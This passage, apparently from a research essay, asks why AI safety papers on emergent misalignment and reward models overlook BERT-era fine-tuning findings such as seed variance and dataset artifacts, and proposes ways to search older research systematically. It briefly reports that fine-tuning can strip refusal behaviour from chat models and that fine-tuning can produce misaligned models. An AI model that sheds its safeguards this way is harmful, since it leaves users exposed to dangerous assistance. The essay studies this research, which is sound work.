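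A rough calculation supports them. The number of language-processing preprints grew about 32-fold in those nine years, doubling about every 1.8 years. If a field keeps growing at that rate, about 85% of its papers are less than five years old, so researchers who picked references at random would cite mostly recent work. The field probably grew more slowly than the preprint count, because some of the increase came from researchers who were already writing papers and only later began to post them as preprints.

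Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) disagree with Nguyen and Eger in *Citation Amnesia*. They analyzed a sample of about 1% of the papers in each field, drawn from a database of about 240 million. They found that many fields, including psychology and the humanities, had recently begun to cite old work less. The decline was largest in natural language processing, at 12.8% from its peak, compared with 5.5% in machine learning.

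To test whether growth explained the change, Wahle and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers published each year:

adjusted age = average age of cited works / log(number of papers + 1)

The adjusted figure for natural language processing still fell by 10.4%, so they concluded that growth wasn't the main cause. This test is weak because the adjusted figure falls whenever a field grows. Suppose the average cited work is always ten years old, but the field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000. The adjusted figure drops by 25% even though citation habits haven't changed. An adjustment meant to remove the effect of growth should raise the figure in years with more papers.

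For the BERT papers, it doesn't matter much who is right, because almost nine-tenths of the decline in natural language processing had happened by 2018, when BERT appeared, according to Nguyen and Eger's figures. BERT-era researchers were already working in a field that made little use of older work. Those who study reward models and those who study emergent misalignment also work in the same fast-moving fields, so a general trend can't explain why one group used the BERT-era work more than the other.

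### Separate communities

Perhaps safety researchers and language researchers don't work together. The best numbers on divisions of this kind come from Roytburg and Miller (2025), whose *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. In their terms, safety research deals with problems such as deceptive AI and loss of control, while ethics research deals with present harms such as discrimination.

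The researchers found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between people in the same group. A few people and papers connected the two groups, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections. When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of ties within a group rose to 90.7%.

The separation is less complete than those figures suggest. The map included only authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had both safety and ethics in their work. Roytburg and Miller classified papers by keywords, so some of these authors may have used words from both fields without doing research in both.

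More importantly, this study measures the divide between safety and ethics, not the one between safety and natural language processing. Five of its 12 conference venues are language-processing ones, so many of its safety papers come from inside that field. It also measures who writes papers together rather than who reads or cites whom. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, although much of the work on emergent misalignment first appeared that way.

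A direct test would count how often safety papers that involve fine-tuning cite earlier fine-tuning research, compared with similar papers on other subjects. Until someone does this, the best evidence for a divide is indirect. The clearest link between BERT-era research and reward models came from people who had worked on both, but Andriushchenko's case shows that such people don't always make the connection in print.

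### From fine-tuning to prompting and back

The usual way of working with language models also changed after 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many tasks from instructions or a few examples in its input, a method called prompting. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so it involves no training seed, no new output layer and no forgetting of earlier training. A researcher who entered the field in 2021 could have studied language models for two years without fine-tuning one.

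Chat models that outsiders could fine-tune became widely available in the middle of 2023. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July, and OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers in August. In October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published results from both models showing that fine-tuning could make them stop refusing harmful requests. The timing suggests that safety researchers returned to fine-tuning problems as soon as they had suitable models, after about three years in which many had worked on other things.

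Two studies from 2023 describe how such changes affect a field. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language-processing researchers. They found patterns that recur whenever a new method takes over, but also unprecedented changes, such as researchers coming to rely on the same software. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues compare the arrival of ChatGPT with the period beginning in 2005 when very large statistical models took over machine translation. They argue that some problems, including how to test a system realistically, outlast each change of method. Saphra knew one of these problems well from her work with Juneja on the two groups of BERT models.

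Neither study tests whether the move to prompting made researchers forget what they knew about fine-tuning. That move can't be the full explanation, because the companies that built chat models never stopped fine-tuning them. Researchers outside those companies probably moved away from fine-tuning more than those inside did.

### Closed models and expensive tests

Outsiders can't repeat some BERT-era experiments on a closed model such as GPT-4o. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT with five different seeds, and only OpenAI could do that with GPT-4o. Customers also can't get copies of the model from partway through fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein write that Anthropic and Google didn't offer fine-tuning, which left GPT-4o as the only closed model they could test.

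This explains why some checks are missing from the first studies of GPT-4o, but not why citations are missing, and it doesn't apply to most of the later work. All four emergent misalignment papers in the table fine-tuned open models, which researchers can vary however they like. Access didn't always lead to more repeats. Wang and colleagues worked at OpenAI and had access to GPT-4o's internals, yet they ran one of their experiments, on sarcasm and absurd answers, with only one seed per dataset.

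The resources needed for repeated runs were probably a bigger obstacle. Fine-tuning BERT took at most an hour on one processor, and scoring a run on RTE meant comparing 277 labels with an answer key. When Zhang and colleagues compared learning schedules, scoring one run on the full set of questions about harm meant generating 100 answers to each of 320 questions and having another model judge all 32,000. They write that limited resources made them selective about their use of judge models. A team that knew the BERT literature well might still have decided it didn't have the resources to run 25 seeds.

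### Different words for the same things

BERT researchers wrote about annotation artifacts, degenerate runs and intermediate tasks, while safety researchers write about misalignment, reward hacking and the alignment tax. A search for "misalignment" in 2025 would probably have found none of the ten older papers, since none was about models with bad intentions.

This must have made the older work harder to find, but in two cases the newer and older papers shared a term. *An Emergent Mirage* warns about "dataset artifacts", and Gururangan and colleagues had put "annotation artifacts" in their title. Zhang and colleagues looked for alternative "local minima", the term McCoy, Min and Linzen had used to explain why their 100 copies of BERT differed. Searching for either term with "fine-tuning" might have turned up the older papers. These teams may never have searched, because they had no reason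 to think that a problem with a new name had already come up in older models.

The word "emergent" may have encouraged that view, since it suggests something that small models lack. A reader who took the word literally wouldn't have expected to learn much from BERT.

### Newcomers and the belief in scale

Many people writing about AI safety are new to it. Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection of conference papers on safety and ethics, 78% had written only one of the papers. The figure doesn't show what else they had read. Some were probably students, and others may have come from natural language processing and known its older results well.

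Growth would also make it harder for knowledge to pass from person to person. When a field doubles every two years, about half of its members have been there for less than two years, even if nobody leaves. Much practical knowledge about training never gets into papers, or appears only in an appendix, so newcomers have to learn it from colleagues who remember it. A field that grows this fast has fewer such colleagues for each newcomer.

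Researchers may also have believed that larger models no longer had the old problems. There is little direct evidence of this, but the belief would have been reasonable, because researchers had already found a fix for most of BERT's failed runs. Once a fix becomes standard, people can use it without knowing why it was first recommended. Merton called this obliteration by incorporation, meaning that an idea becomes so widely accepted that its source is forgotten. Researchers who fine-tune models today usually get a corrected version of Adam from their software, so they have no reason to look up the papers that traced BERT's failures to the missing correction.

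Software could not fix the problems that other results had identified. Researchers still have to remember that models with equal scores may behave differently in other settings, or that one set of answers may be longer than another, and decide to test for it. Larger models hadn't made these findings obsolete either. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining seeds still disagreed at 3 billion weights, about nine times the size of the larger BERT.

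No single explanation fits all the cases. The more plausible ones are the change in methods after GPT-3, the new vocabulary and the number of newcomers, because all three would make an older result harder to come across or recognize. They would matter less to teams, such as Eisenstein and colleagues, that already included someone who knew the work. The age of the papers explains little, and the data on separate communities concern a different divide.

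### Searching ordinary research for safety findings

One proposal is to search ordinary machine-learning research systematically for results that matter to safety, so that making the connection doesn't depend on who joins a team. Roytburg and Miller's study suggests how large such a search might be. They began with 102,329 conference papers, selected those that contained any of 216 keywords, and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers to analyze.

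Searching for safety keywords would miss most of the papers with forgotten findings, because they wouldn't contain those words. Researchers studying random seeds in BERT had no obvious reason to mention alignment or ethics. It would be better to have a language model read every paper and record what the researchers trained, what changed, how they measured it and what they think caused it. A safety team could then search by the pattern of a result, such as "models with the same test score behave differently on new inputs", without knowing what earlier researchers had called it.

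The search would produce many false matches, because almost any new result will resemble something among 100,000 papers. Singh and colleagues point out that deciding whether an older work is good and relevant takes expert judgment. A shared description is only a reason to test whether the old cause also explains the new result.

Researchers could test the method on a past discovery before relying on it. They could give a search system only papers published before 2025 and a description of the insecure-code experiment without its result, then ask what side effects to test for. The system would need a language model trained only on text from before the discovery, since a newer model's training data would probably include the result. A suggestion to test the fine-tuned model on unrelated subjects would have been useful, even if the system didn't predict hostility.

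For most teams, a short list of checks would probably be more useful than a long list of papers. Before training, they could compare the lengths of good and bad answers and test whether a simple classifier can tell them apart without being given the question. Afterwards, they could retrain at least one setup with several random seeds and test the models on subjects outside the training data. BERT researchers had learned to do all of this by 2020, and apart from the extra training runs, these checks take little time or compute.
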